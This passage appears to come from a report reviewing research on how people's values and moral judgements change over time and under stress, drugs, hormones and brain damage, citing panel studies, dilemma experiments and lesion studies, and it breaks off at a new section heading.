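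Few researchers have followed moral reasoning past adolescence. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* notes that those who have done so mostly report more sophisticated reasoning as students go through college, but that their samples were often too small and their studies too short. Some of the growth may come from college itself, where teachers make students argue from more than one point of view.

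Even if everyone moved through Kohlberg's stages in order, we would still know little about how far their values spread. Two people at Stage 4 can both appeal to the law and the social order, while one defends a monarchy and the other a republic.

### How much adults change

Political scientists have often assumed that values settle in early adulthood. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested this on two German panels. One began in 1985, when researchers in West Berlin gave questionnaires to young people through teachers, activists and the local press. Its members were mostly highly educated supporters of the peace movement. The analysis covers 242 of them, who rated ten values on a nine-point scale every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. Their average age rose from 28 to 46 over that period.

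The largest change was in conservation, which here meant social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Its average rose from 4.67 to 5.16, a little under 0.4 of the 1999 standard deviation between people. Concern for others rose by about 0.2 points, and the importance of success and power fell by about the same amount. Openness to change fell by about 0.2 points during the activists' thirties and then returned to exactly its earlier level, so a panel lasting only three years could have recorded the fall without the recovery.

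The other panel represents the general population. Smallenbroek and colleagues studied 7,833 of its members, whose average age rose from 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016. Only 22% gave answers spanning the whole period. On a four-point scale, conservation rose by about 0.4 points and openness fell by about as much, mostly between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

These shifts are less dramatic than their labels suggest. The questionnaire measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, and openness by asking about travel and fulfilling one's potential. A man who cares more about having children at 35 than he did at 21 has not necessarily become more attached to tradition. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested the questions on 1,027 other people and found that the questions fell in the correct quarters of Schwartz's circle. But the conservation score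 was closer to a question about modesty than to the ones about security, conformity and tradition.

They concluded that values are not stable in adulthood. Over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores came from the same people giving different answers at different times, which seems to support that conclusion, but steady individual trends accounted for only about 3% to 6% of the variation. Most of the other changes in people's answers had no steady direction, as would happen if people answered partly according to their mood or misread a question.

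Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 in 2008, who rated the same values seven times over 12 years. They compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people, and at least one person's order almost reversed. That person's values may have changed greatly, or they may have misread the scale.

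The youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992, changed most. They came to care more about security, universalism, benevolence and self-direction, and less about excitement and social recognition. There were only 106 of them, so the details are uncertain. The young valued pleasure more than the old did, but its importance did not change in any generation during the 12 years, so it may not be something people grow out of.

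Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel up to 2019. Leijen and colleagues had kept only the people who answered in every round, and this group was older and slightly better educated than the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also included people who had answered just once or a few times, for a total of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism rose by about 0.021 standard deviations a year (0.23 over 11 years), while stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015 a year (0.17 over 11 years). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a population's answers before and after a shift of 0.23 overlap by about 91%.

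Women rated benevolence and universalism as more important than men did, and achievement and stimulation as less important, with each gap about 0.3 standard deviations. Men and women changed at similar rates on most values, so these gaps narrowed little during adult life. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults as they aged, but less important to older ones.

Both Dutch analyses found that old and young people have different values, but Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu to age. Statistical analysis alone can't separate the two explanations, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth, so any pattern can be described in either way unless one makes further assumptions. If age is responsible, today's young people will come to hold values like those of today's old people,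 whereas a generational gap will last until one of the groups has died out.

### Whether people drift apart

Much of the change in people's relative positions between rounds of the Dutch panel does not seem to have lasted. Leijen and colleagues found that the correlation between scores on a value in successive rounds, one to three years apart, was only 0.53. If lasting change had caused this, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 after six such steps (0.53 to the sixth power), but the average correlation between 2008 and 2020 was 0.44.

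Most of the instability must therefore come from error and passing moods, which lower the correlation between any two rounds by about the same amount, however far apart they are. If every round contains the same share of error and people's true values change at a constant rate, the two correlations imply that about 45% of the variation in a single round is error, and that people's true values in 2008 and 2020 correlate at about 0.8. This is a rough estimate, but it fits other evidence. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks, when hardly anyone's values can have changed much.

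A correlation of 0.8 still leaves room for people to fan out, as Ann and Eve did in the invented example about tradition. The growth curves that Leijen and colleagues fitted to their data make it possible to check. Each curve has a starting level and a yearly change, both of which differ from person to person. After 12 years, the variance between people equals:

- the variance of the starting levels,
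- plus 144 times the variance of the yearly changes,
- plus 24 times the covariance between the two, which is negative if people who start high tend to come down.

For power, this gives 0.443 + 0.245 − 0.072 = 0.616. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, therefore grew from 0.67 to 0.78. The table shows the same calculation for all nine values, along with the raw correlations.

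| Value | Correlation, 2008 to 2020 | Spread in 2008 | Spread in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Universalism | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Self-direction | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Stimulation | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hedonism | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Achievement | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Power | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Security | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

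People came to differ noticeably more on power, though the panel measured it with a single question about social recognition. The spread may have grown by about a tenth for hedonism and universalism, and it hardly changed for the other six values. Leijen and colleagues rounded their estimates, so small differences in the table mean little. People changed in different ways, which on its own would have widened the spread, but those who started far from the average also tended to move back towards it.

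The calculation compares people of the same generation, sex, education and age. The generations moved closer together on several values. In 2008, the youngest generation rated excitement about 0.98 points higher than the oldest did, and by 2020 the estimated gap was about 0.33 points. On the whole, these people did not drift apart, but 12 years is a short time, and they were all humans living in one rich and peaceful country.

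### The values people hold most strongly

An average correlation also hides differences between the values a person cares about deeply and those that hardly matter to her. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians in 2017 and again in 2019. They showed people sets of five values and asked them to choose the most and least important in each set, so nobody could rate every value highly.

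Over the two years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.55 across the 20 values. Lake and colleagues then estimated this correlation at different levels of importance. It averaged 0.77 around the 80th percentile, where people cared about a value more than most others did, and roughly 0.35 around the 20th. The difference was especially large for wealth and control over resources, at 0.92 and 0.25. By contrast, personality traits such as sociability were about equally stable in people who had a lot of them and people who had little.

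Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. Someone who treasures tradition keeps the festivals and teaches them to her children, and each time the value becomes a more settled part of how she sees herself. Someone who cares little about tradition has no such habits, so his answer depends more on how he feels that day. Benevolence and security were exceptions. Society expects everyone to look after their friends and relatives, so people may do so whether or not they value benevolence more than others do.

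The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. Each score is based on the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices and runs from 0.25 to 4, with 1 as the neutral point. This stretches differences between high scores and squeezes differences between low ones, which can make the estimated correlation rise towards the top of the scale. A supplementary check that included ordinary rating scales gave a result in the same direction, but the exact figures should not be given much weight. Fewer than half the original participants returned after a year, and those who did were older and cared more about rules and security.

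If the pattern is real, people change least in what matters most to them. That makes an ordinary person fairly predictable even when her lower-ranked values keep changing. The same pattern would be less reassuring in a very powerful agent, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the greatest harm comes to things the agent's goal leaves out entirely.

### Migration, crises and the pandemic

Most of these people led fairly settled lives. Other researchers have looked for change where they most expected it, among people who had emigrated, become parents, or lived through an earthquake, a terrorist attack, the financial crisis of 2008 or the Covid-19 pandemic. Lake and colleagues and both Dutch analyses cite studies that found changes in values after such events. Many of these studies measured values only twice, which can reveal a change but not whether it lasted. The activists' openness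 to change took over a decade to recover, so two measurements could have missed the recovery.

Another difficulty is that people partly choose what happens to them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study by Anat Bardi and others of police trainees in England, who answered questions about their values before training and nine months later. The results suggested that training strengthens certain values most in the people who already hold them strongly. If a career attracts people with particular values and then reinforces those values, it moves recruits further from everyone else. People who can choose their surroundings freely might therefore diverge more, which is the opposite of the movement towards the average in the Dutch panel.

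People's answers also change with the economy. Smallenbroek and Stanciu matched each Dutch interview with the unemployment rate and economic growth at the time. When unemployment was high, people gave universalism lower priority. When the economy was growing, they gave higher priority to benevolence and achievement and lower priority to excitement. Unemployment also lowered people's ratings of all the values, and growth raised them. Raw ratings could therefore make it look as if people care less about everything in a recession, even when the order of their priorities hasn't changed.

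Smallenbroek and Stanciu stopped at 2019 to keep the pandemic out of their data, while Leijen and colleagues used data from rounds up to 2020. The two analyses still agree on most of the changes, so the start of the pandemic is unlikely to have produced the main results. This comparison doesn't show how the following two years affected people.

### The same dilemma a week later

People's values usually change little over years, but their verdicts on particular cases can change within days. Researchers gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas that each set one life against five, then repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later with different names for the characters. Participants gave their verdicts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

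The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the dilemma, and averaged 0.66. Helzer and colleagues had also found a correlation of 0.66 in 2017, for people's average yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas. About 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, the rating crossed the middle of the scale, meaning that the person switched between approving of the killing and opposing it. These reversals averaged 3.6 points out of a possible six. They came from many participants changing their verdict on one or two dilemmas, rather than from a few erratic people.

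To find out whether people changed their answers because they had thought the cases over, the researchers asked the same people a third time, again after about a week, and 241 gave usable answers. Nearly half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone in the meantime, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Those people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Tests of open-mindedness and of the tendency to reflect did not reliably predict whose answers would change.

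People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Random error produces this pattern, whereas a considered change of mind would normally last. If someone who mildly approves of an act answers 3, then carelessly answers 5, then returns to 3, the one stray answer counts as two reversals.

Measurement error could therefore explain many of the changes. The participants were judging imaginary deaths on a computer, for a dollar a round, and might be much more consistent if the decision were real. Tiredness, drink and other temporary influences may also have affected some answers. Still, many researchers have used one or a few such dilemmas to sort people into utilitarians and deontologists. On these figures, about one person in seven sorted by a single dilemma would be classified differently a week later.

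Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as judgements about more familiar moral questions, even though the dilemmas are unusually hard. The familiar questions came from two questionnaires, one about moral foundations and one about morality as cooperation, and both got similarly stable answers. Again, most people who changed their answers could not point to a reason for the change.

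### The dispute over moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, people's moral and political views grow out of a few inborn concerns, usually listed as harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity. People weigh these differently, and conservatives tend to care more than liberals do about the last three.

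Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, drew three predictions from the theory. A person's foundations should be fairly stable, changes in them should lead to changes in political views, and they should be partly heritable. They questioned Australian twins twice, about two years apart. Comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people, allows researchers to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is inherited. Smith and colleagues reported that people's foundations changed substantially between the two rounds, did little to explain changes in political attitudes, and showed little sign of being heritable.

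Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal, and he published his review as *Are moral foundations heritable?* (Haidt, 2016). He thought the design was good but that the first round had barely measured the foundations. It had used ten questions, two for each foundation, and his group had dropped three of the ten from its own questionnaire because they worked badly. The second round used a better version with 20 questions.

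Haidt tested the short version on 28,596 people who had answered all the questions. He calculated its *reliability*, which measures how closely people's answers to questions about the same thing agree. A score with no error would have a reliability of 1. The average was 0.74 for his group's standard questionnaire, 0.71 for the version with 20 questions and 0.53 for the ten questions used in the first round. So even if people's foundations hadn't changed at all, the expected correlation between the two rounds would be only about 0.61, the square root of 0.53 × 0.71.

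Measurement error also lowers estimates of heritability, because it makes identical twins look less alike. If genes explained 40% of the true differences in a foundation, the estimate from a measure with a reliability of 0.53 would be about 21%. Haidt compared the study to judging whether one mountain has changed by having his eight-year-old son draw it twice, while judging another from photographs. The photographs stand for the measure of political ideology, for which Smith and colleagues used 23 questions.

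Smith and colleagues had defended the short version by showing that its scores correlated with those on the 20-question version at 0.73 to 0.88. But the longer version includes all the short version's questions, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Haidt averaged two columns of random numbers and found that the result correlated at 0.74 with the average of four columns that included those two.

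Haidt was defending his own theory, but his statistical point is sound. Smith and colleagues' data cannot establish that the foundations are unstable, though this does not show that they are stable. Better evidence comes from people who took the full questionnaire twice. Haidt's group reported correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for the five foundations, while a study by Curry and others found 0.46 to 0.75. Haidt also thought it unlikely that moral concerns would be one of the few parts of personality that are not inherited. Lake and colleagues cite research that supports him, which found values about as heritable as personality traits, but it concerns Schwartz's values rather than Haidt's foundations.

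### How steady priorities produce unsteady verdicts

A single verdict can change from week to week while the values behind it last for decades, because the verdict depends on which consideration is stronger at the time. Suppose a woman's concern for saving lives has a strength of 5.2 and her reluctance to kill 5.0, and each varies by up to half a point from day to day. She will usually say that the man on the footbridge should be pushed, but on many days she will say the opposite. Her neighbour, whose figures are 7 and 3, will give the same answer every time. If they rated ten values in a survey, they would look equally stable, since neither person's priorities would have moved by more than half a point.

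On this account, dilemmas that set two strong values against each other should produce the most reversals, and people with nearly balanced values should reverse most often. Rehren's comparison gives little support to the first prediction, since answers to ordinary moral statements were about as unstable as answers to dilemmas. Many reversals probably come from error in answering any single question rather than from fluctuating concerns like the woman's in the example. Under either explanation, one answer is weak evidence of a person's values, and an average over many answers is considerably stronger evidence because the fluctuations partly cancel out.

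These reversals also affect how to read experiments that try to change people's judgements. If someone had given the British participants a pill before the second round, without an untreated group for comparison, the pill would have seemed to reverse one verdict in seven.

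## What stress and drug experiments do to moral judgement

Most experiments on stress and moral judgement assign volunteers at random to two groups, so that ordinary changes of mind affect both groups equally. One group takes the *Trier Social Stress Test*, in which they give a speech and do difficult mental arithmetic in front of judges, while the other group does something less stressful. The experimenters measure cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in everyone's saliva to check that the test worked. Both groups then judge the same moral dilemmas.

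In *Stress alters personal moral decision making*, Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues (2012) split 65 undergraduates in Trinidad into a stressed group and a control group. Each student answered 30 dilemmas. Some were non-moral, some were impersonal, such as whether to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people towards one, and some were personal, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The stressed students gave significantly fewer utilitarian answers to the personal dilemmas, but their answers to the rest did not differ reliably from the control group's. Students whose cortisol rose more also gave fewer utilitarian answers to the personal dilemmas. The correlation was −0.27, so the rise in cortisol accounted for about 7% of the variation between students in those answers.

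Psychologists usually explain this with the *dual-process theory*, which holds that people have a quick emotional reaction against doing harm and a slower ability to weigh consequences. In-Mind's *How stress influences our morality* argues that stress keeps people from thinking a situation over, so they follow their gut reaction. The reaction is strongest when they would have to do the harm with their own hands.

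Results for cortisol itself are inconsistent. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviewed 20 studies, six of them on cortisol. In one of these, Starcke, Polzer and colleagues (2011) gave 20 people the Trier test and then asked them about everyday conflicts between helping others and helping themselves. In the most emotional cases, people with more cortisol made fewer altruistic choices, with a correlation of −0.56. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.16 and −0.80. Singer and others, who also used everyday dilemmas, later found the opposite among 50 men, with a correlation of +0.35, but found no significant correlation in a later group of 40 men.

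### Separating consequences, norms and reluctance to act

A utilitarian answer may show only that someone is less bothered by doing harm. People with many psychopathic traits, for example, tend to give such answers, but it would be odd to conclude that they are unusually devoted to the general good (Gawronski and Ng, 2024, *Beyond Trolleyology*).

The utilitarian answer also nearly always requires acting. Gawronski and Ng imagine a different footbridge case, in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path and you could save him by grabbing his arm, but the five would then die. Someone who refused to push him because they respect his life should grab his arm, while someone who simply prefers not to intervene will leave him alone in both cases.

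The *CNI model*, named after consequences, norms and inaction, separates these motives by presenting each dilemma in four versions. In one dilemma, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two of the versions, you decide whether to give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these, and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two, you decide whether to take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her life but risk spreading the deadly virus or the mild one.

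The model describes a person's answers with three probabilities. With probability *C*, she does whatever has the better consequences. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she declines to act with probability *I*. Her chance of acting in an ordinary trolley-type dilemma is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). If C is 0.2, N is 0.25 and I is 0.5, her chance is 0.2 + 0.3, or 50%.

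The table starts from those figures and shows three invented changes, each of which lowers the chance of acting in the trolley-type case to 40%.

| Version of the dilemma | At first | Norms matter more (N = 0.5) | More reluctance to act (I = 0.67) | Consequences matter less (C = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good than harm (trolley type) | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
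| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm than good | 30% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good than harm | 70% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more harm than good | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

An experiment that used only trolley-type dilemmas would show the same drop in utilitarian answers in all three cases. An older method, *process dissociation*, adds the dilemmas in the second row, so researchers can detect when consequences matter less to someone. They still can't distinguish respect for norms from reluctance to act, because those two columns differ only in the last two rows.

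Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that had applied the model to psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15), so they are not more utilitarian in the sense of giving more weight to consequences. The model's three probabilities differ in reliability. When Americans took the test twice, a month apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. Gawronski and Ng also stress that the probabilities describe patterns in people's answers, so a high N doesn't prove that anyone consciously thought about a norm.

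### Acute stress under the newer methods

In *Deconfounding the effects of acute stress on abstract moral dilemma judgment*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) applied the CNI model to 78 students. The stressed students gave more deontological answers than the control group. They were more sensitive to norms but also more reluctant to act, so part of what looked like stronger moral principle was a preference for inaction.

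The hard arithmetic in the Trier test tires people as well as stressing them, and mental tiredness alone might change their answers. In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, Li, Gao and Zhang (2022) tried to avoid this problem by telling 26 students that they would soon have to give a speech on their own cognitive abilities, in front of a camera and two experimenters. The students had three minutes to prepare, then judged the dilemmas, and only then learned that there would be no speech. Another 27 students spent the three minutes remembering their last holiday.

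The students who expected to speak had heart rates about 12 beats a minute above their resting level, compared with less than one beat for the control group. They gave an average of 2.9 utilitarian answers to six trolley-type dilemmas, while the control group gave 4.2. The difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, is large for psychology, though small experiments that find an effect often exaggerate its size.

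Li and colleagues used process dissociation and concluded that stress had strengthened deontological inclinations but had not changed utilitarian ones. The stressed group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure and 0.49 lower on the utilitarian one. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only 53 people, that is weak evidence that stress had no effect on utilitarian inclinations.

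They also asked the students how unpleasant each dilemma felt. The stressed students found the dilemmas much more unpleasant, and this difference statistically accounted for their stronger deontological inclinations. Dreading a speech may therefore make the thought of killing someone harder to bear without changing what a student cares about.

### Chronic stress

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, asked 197 Chinese students how stressed they had felt over the past month and gave them 24 CNI dilemmas. Students who reported more stress gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers, with a correlation of −0.16. Zhang and colleagues then split the students into a more stressed and a less stressed half. The halves differed reliably in their reluctance to act, but not in their sensitivity to consequences or norms. Reluctance to act is the least reliable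 of the three measures.

Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed the original data in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. The students had answered on a six-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues had reduced to yes or no. When Zou and colleagues did the same, students under more stress were still slightly less inclined to act. When they used the full scale, the correlation on one version of the stress questionnaire shrank from −0.15 to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. This small change mainly shows how weak the original result was.

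Their replication is better evidence. Zou and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 208 people aged 17 to 89 from an online panel. The correlation between chronic stress and utilitarian answers was +0.07, in the opposite direction from the original and not statistically significant. They analysed the answers with four methods, including the CNI model and an alternative that Liu had helped to develop, and none showed an effect. The plausible range for the correlation is roughly −0.07 to +0.20, which excludes the original estimate of −0.16. Without that range, the null result would be weak evidence against the original finding, because a study of this size would detect a true correlation of −0.16 only about two-thirds of the time.

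Studies from the pandemic are no clearer. For *Changes in moral decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Enikolopov, Medvedeva and colleagues surveyed 311 people online in spring 2020. The average number of utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas rose from 2.84 in March and April to 3.17 in May, whereas the laboratory results would predict a fall. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (2025) describes another study in which people who were more tired of Covid news made more utilitarian choices in dilemmas about Covid. It suggests that the type of dilemma matters, since impersonal cases provoke weaker emotions. But researchers could not randomly assign people to live through a pandemic, and the news may have changed what participants believed about sacrificing some people's interests for others'.

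### Whether stress pushes people apart

An average can fall because everyone changes a little or because some people change a lot. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, predicted that the effect of stress would depend on the person. They thought honest people need self-control to cheat and habitual cheats need it to be honest. If stress weakens self-control, it should therefore make honest people cheat less and habitual cheats cheat more.

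Researchers gave 120 students pairs of cartoons and told them that every pair contained three differences. The students had six seconds to look at each pair and could earn up to 40 cents by saying they had found all three, usually without having to point them out. Half the pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed the money for these was cheating. In the first round, students cheated on 43% of these opportunities on average, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

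Some of the students then had to put a hand in ice water and count backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, while an unsympathetic experimenter corrected their mistakes and a camera appeared to film them. The rest put a hand in lukewarm water and counted to 25. Everyone then played a second round.

Speer and colleagues left out the tenth of students who cheated most and the tenth who cheated least, because they had little room to change, and analysed the other 96. Their estimates imply that stress roughly doubled the odds of cheating on a given pair for a student whose first-round cheating was one standard deviation above average, and cut the odds by about a quarter for a student one standard deviation below. When they included everyone, the effect appeared mainly among the cheaters.

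This kind of change would spread people further apart, but the effect was small. In the second round, the standard deviation of cheating rates was 31 percentage points among stressed students and 29 among the others. The published statistical model also treats dozens of choices by the same student as independent, apart from how much that student cheated earlier, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Speer and colleagues did not measure cortisol or heart rate, so they relied on earlier evidence that the ice-water test causes stress.

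The students who were dreading a speech showed a bigger difference in spread. Their utilitarian answers, out of six, had a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 0.99 in the control group. If this holds up in larger samples, stress may increase disagreement about dilemmas as well as shift the average. Some of the students may have barely reacted to the speech while others became much less willing to harm anyone.

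### Testosterone and oxytocin

Giving people a hormone tests its effects more directly than putting them under stress, which changes many things at once. Freitas and Osório conclude that testosterone tends to go with utilitarian judgements, especially in women. The four trials in their review that gave people testosterone offer little support for this:

| Volunteers | Single dose | Effect on utilitarian answers |
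|---|---|---|
| 20 women | 0.5 mg under the tongue | None on average |
| 20 women | 0.5 mg under the tongue | More, but only in personal dilemmas where the victim would otherwise live |
| 30 men | 150 mg in a skin gel | None |
| 200 men and women, half given a placebo | 14 mg in a nasal spray | Fewer |

In both groups of women, the hormone's effect seemed to depend on the ratio of index to ring finger length, which some researchers use as a rough sign of exposure to testosterone before birth. But in dilemmas where the victim would die anyway, the correlation between this ratio and the hormone's effect was 0.67 in one trial and 0.03 in the other. With 20 women and several types of dilemma to choose from, such patterns can easily arise by chance.

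Skylar Brannon and others ran the largest trial. Freitas and Osório scored its methods at 79%, while none of the other three trials reached 45%. The trial used the CNI model and found that a dose of testosterone made people more sensitive to moral norms, by about half a standard deviation. But volunteers with naturally high testosterone were less sensitive to norms than the rest, by about the same amount. The difference between people with high and low natural levels therefore can't simply be an effect of the hormone in their blood at the time. Men and women differ in much besides testosterone, and so do people of the same sex.

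Oxytocin, which is involved in bonding between parents and children, has no simple effect on moral judgement either. In one trial with 48 men, it did not change the share of utilitarian answers. In another, men who received it became more willing to approve of harming someone for their own benefit in personal dilemmas, while women became less willing.

### Serotonin

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave a small group of healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram. This antidepressant increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. On other days the same volunteers took a placebo or a drug that acts mainly on a different chemical. On citalopram they were more likely to say that harming one person to save several is forbidden, but only in the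 more emotional, personal dilemmas. The effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

The volunteers also played a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Citalopram made them less likely to reject unfair offers. Crockett and colleagues suggested that both results occurred because the drug makes people more averse to harming others. Rejecting an offer harms the other player by costing them money.

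The first experiment used ordinary dilemmas, so a greater reluctance to act could also explain its result. In 2015 Crockett and others tested the idea that serotonin affects how much people mind causing harm by letting people trade money for real electric shocks. Those on citalopram gave up more money to spare themselves and strangers from pain. This supports the idea, but the experiment extends the first rather than repeating it, and Crockett led both.

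Her explanation comes closer than most to describing a change in values, because how much people mind another person's pain is part of what they care about. But a volunteer who gives up a few extra pounds on the day she takes a pill may return to her usual amount when the drug wears off.

### How long the effects last

Speer and colleagues scheduled their second round of cartoons to fit within the roughly 15 minutes they expected the stress to last. The hormone trials that Freitas and Osório reviewed all used single doses. These experiments can show that a healthy person's verdicts shift while her body is in an unusual state, but her values have changed lastingly only if she still answers differently after that state has passed. Since C and N are fairly stable over a month, researchers could look for a lasting change by testing the same people before the treatment and again some weeks later,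 along with a questionnaire about their wider priorities.

Researchers would also need treatments strong enough to have lasting effects, and these are hard to justify in healthy volunteers. Zhang and colleagues note that it would be unethical to make people chronically stressed for research, and suggest studying patients with depression or post-traumatic stress instead. To study permanent changes to the brain, researchers likewise rely on people who already have brain damage from injury or disease.

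## What brain injury and disease reveal about the physical basis of values

Brain damage alters a mind more than giving a stressful speech or taking a pill does, and often permanently. Researchers who study morality have focused most on the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. People who lose this region as adults usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt.

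In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared how 50 scenarios were judged by six patients with prefrontal damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Two of the six patients had lost the tissue in tumour operations and four after a blood vessel burst. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Based largely on their families' reports, a neuropsychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as somewhat less impaired.

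| Type of scenario | Number | Example | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | | Much like the others |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like the others |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, as nearly everyone did |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Approved more often than either other group in all 13 |

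In the high-conflict cases, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If healthy people approved of an act 30% of the time, odds 4.7 times as high would put the patients' approval at about 67%. These figures are very uncertain because there were only six patients, but *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists other lesion studies with the same result. In one of them, the patients also lacked the usual skin response that signals emotion before they endorsed harming someone.

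The patients refused all eight low-conflict acts, so they were not ready to do just anything. This counts against the explanation that the damage simply made them less reluctant to act, which was possible because answering "yes" always meant acting. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients without the usual emotional reaction fall back on rules they still know, such as "don't hurt people" and "saving more lives is better." These rules conflict only in the high-conflict cases.

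In the bargaining game that Crockett's volunteers played, patients with this damage also reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple loss of emotion can't explain both results, since these patients seem to overreact to unfairness. Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested that the patients feel little concern for others but lose their temper easily when provoked, which would explain both. Citalopram had the opposite effect on both. If that drug makes people more averse to harming others, as Crockett thinks, the damage may make them less so.

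Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients who had lost much of the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. The patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and skin measurements showed more emotional arousal. Two people who had always agreed about such cases could therefore disagree after different injuries.

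### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the front and sides of the brain. Its behavioural variant usually begins with a change in character rather than forgetfulness. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of how often people with various brain diseases break the law. The average rate was 53% for the behavioural variant, 35% for a related disease in which people lose the meanings of words, 12% for Alzheimer's disease and 6% for diseases like Parkinson's.

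These figures include urinating in public and traffic offences as well as theft and assault, and most of the offences were minor. Only 339 of the 236,360 patients in the studies were diagnosed with the behavioural variant. Still, most offenders with frontotemporal dementia had no previous criminal record, so the disease was probably responsible. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions*, a review by the neurologist Mario Mendez, reports that 14% of patients with the behavioural variant first came to a specialist because of a crime, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's.

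Schroeter and colleagues also describe Finnish research that matched the medical records of about 90,000 people with police records. People with frontotemporal dementia broke the law more often than the general population in the four years before their diagnosis, but no more often afterwards. Closer supervision and growing disability could explain the fall, so it doesn't show that anyone's old values had returned.

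Many patients with frontotemporal dementia can still say what is right and wrong. In *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Mendez, Anderson and Shapira, 2005), 26 patients rated the wrongness of 24 acts, such as keeping extra change a shop gave them by mistake. Their ratings did not differ reliably from those of 26 people with Alzheimer's or 26 healthy people. Most people in every group said they would flip a switch to send a trolley towards one person instead of five. But 58% of the patients with frontotemporal dementia said they would push a man off a footbridge to save the five, compared with 23% of those with Alzheimer's and 19% of the healthy people. The patients with frontotemporal dementia showed no discomfort about either decision.

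The disease may affect moral judgement more widely than the injuries that Koenigs and colleagues studied. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that patients with the behavioural variant often consider a failed attempt to harm someone permissible. It also finds their judgement especially poor in low-conflict cases, where Koenigs's six patients answered normally.

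### Losing a value, a feeling or control

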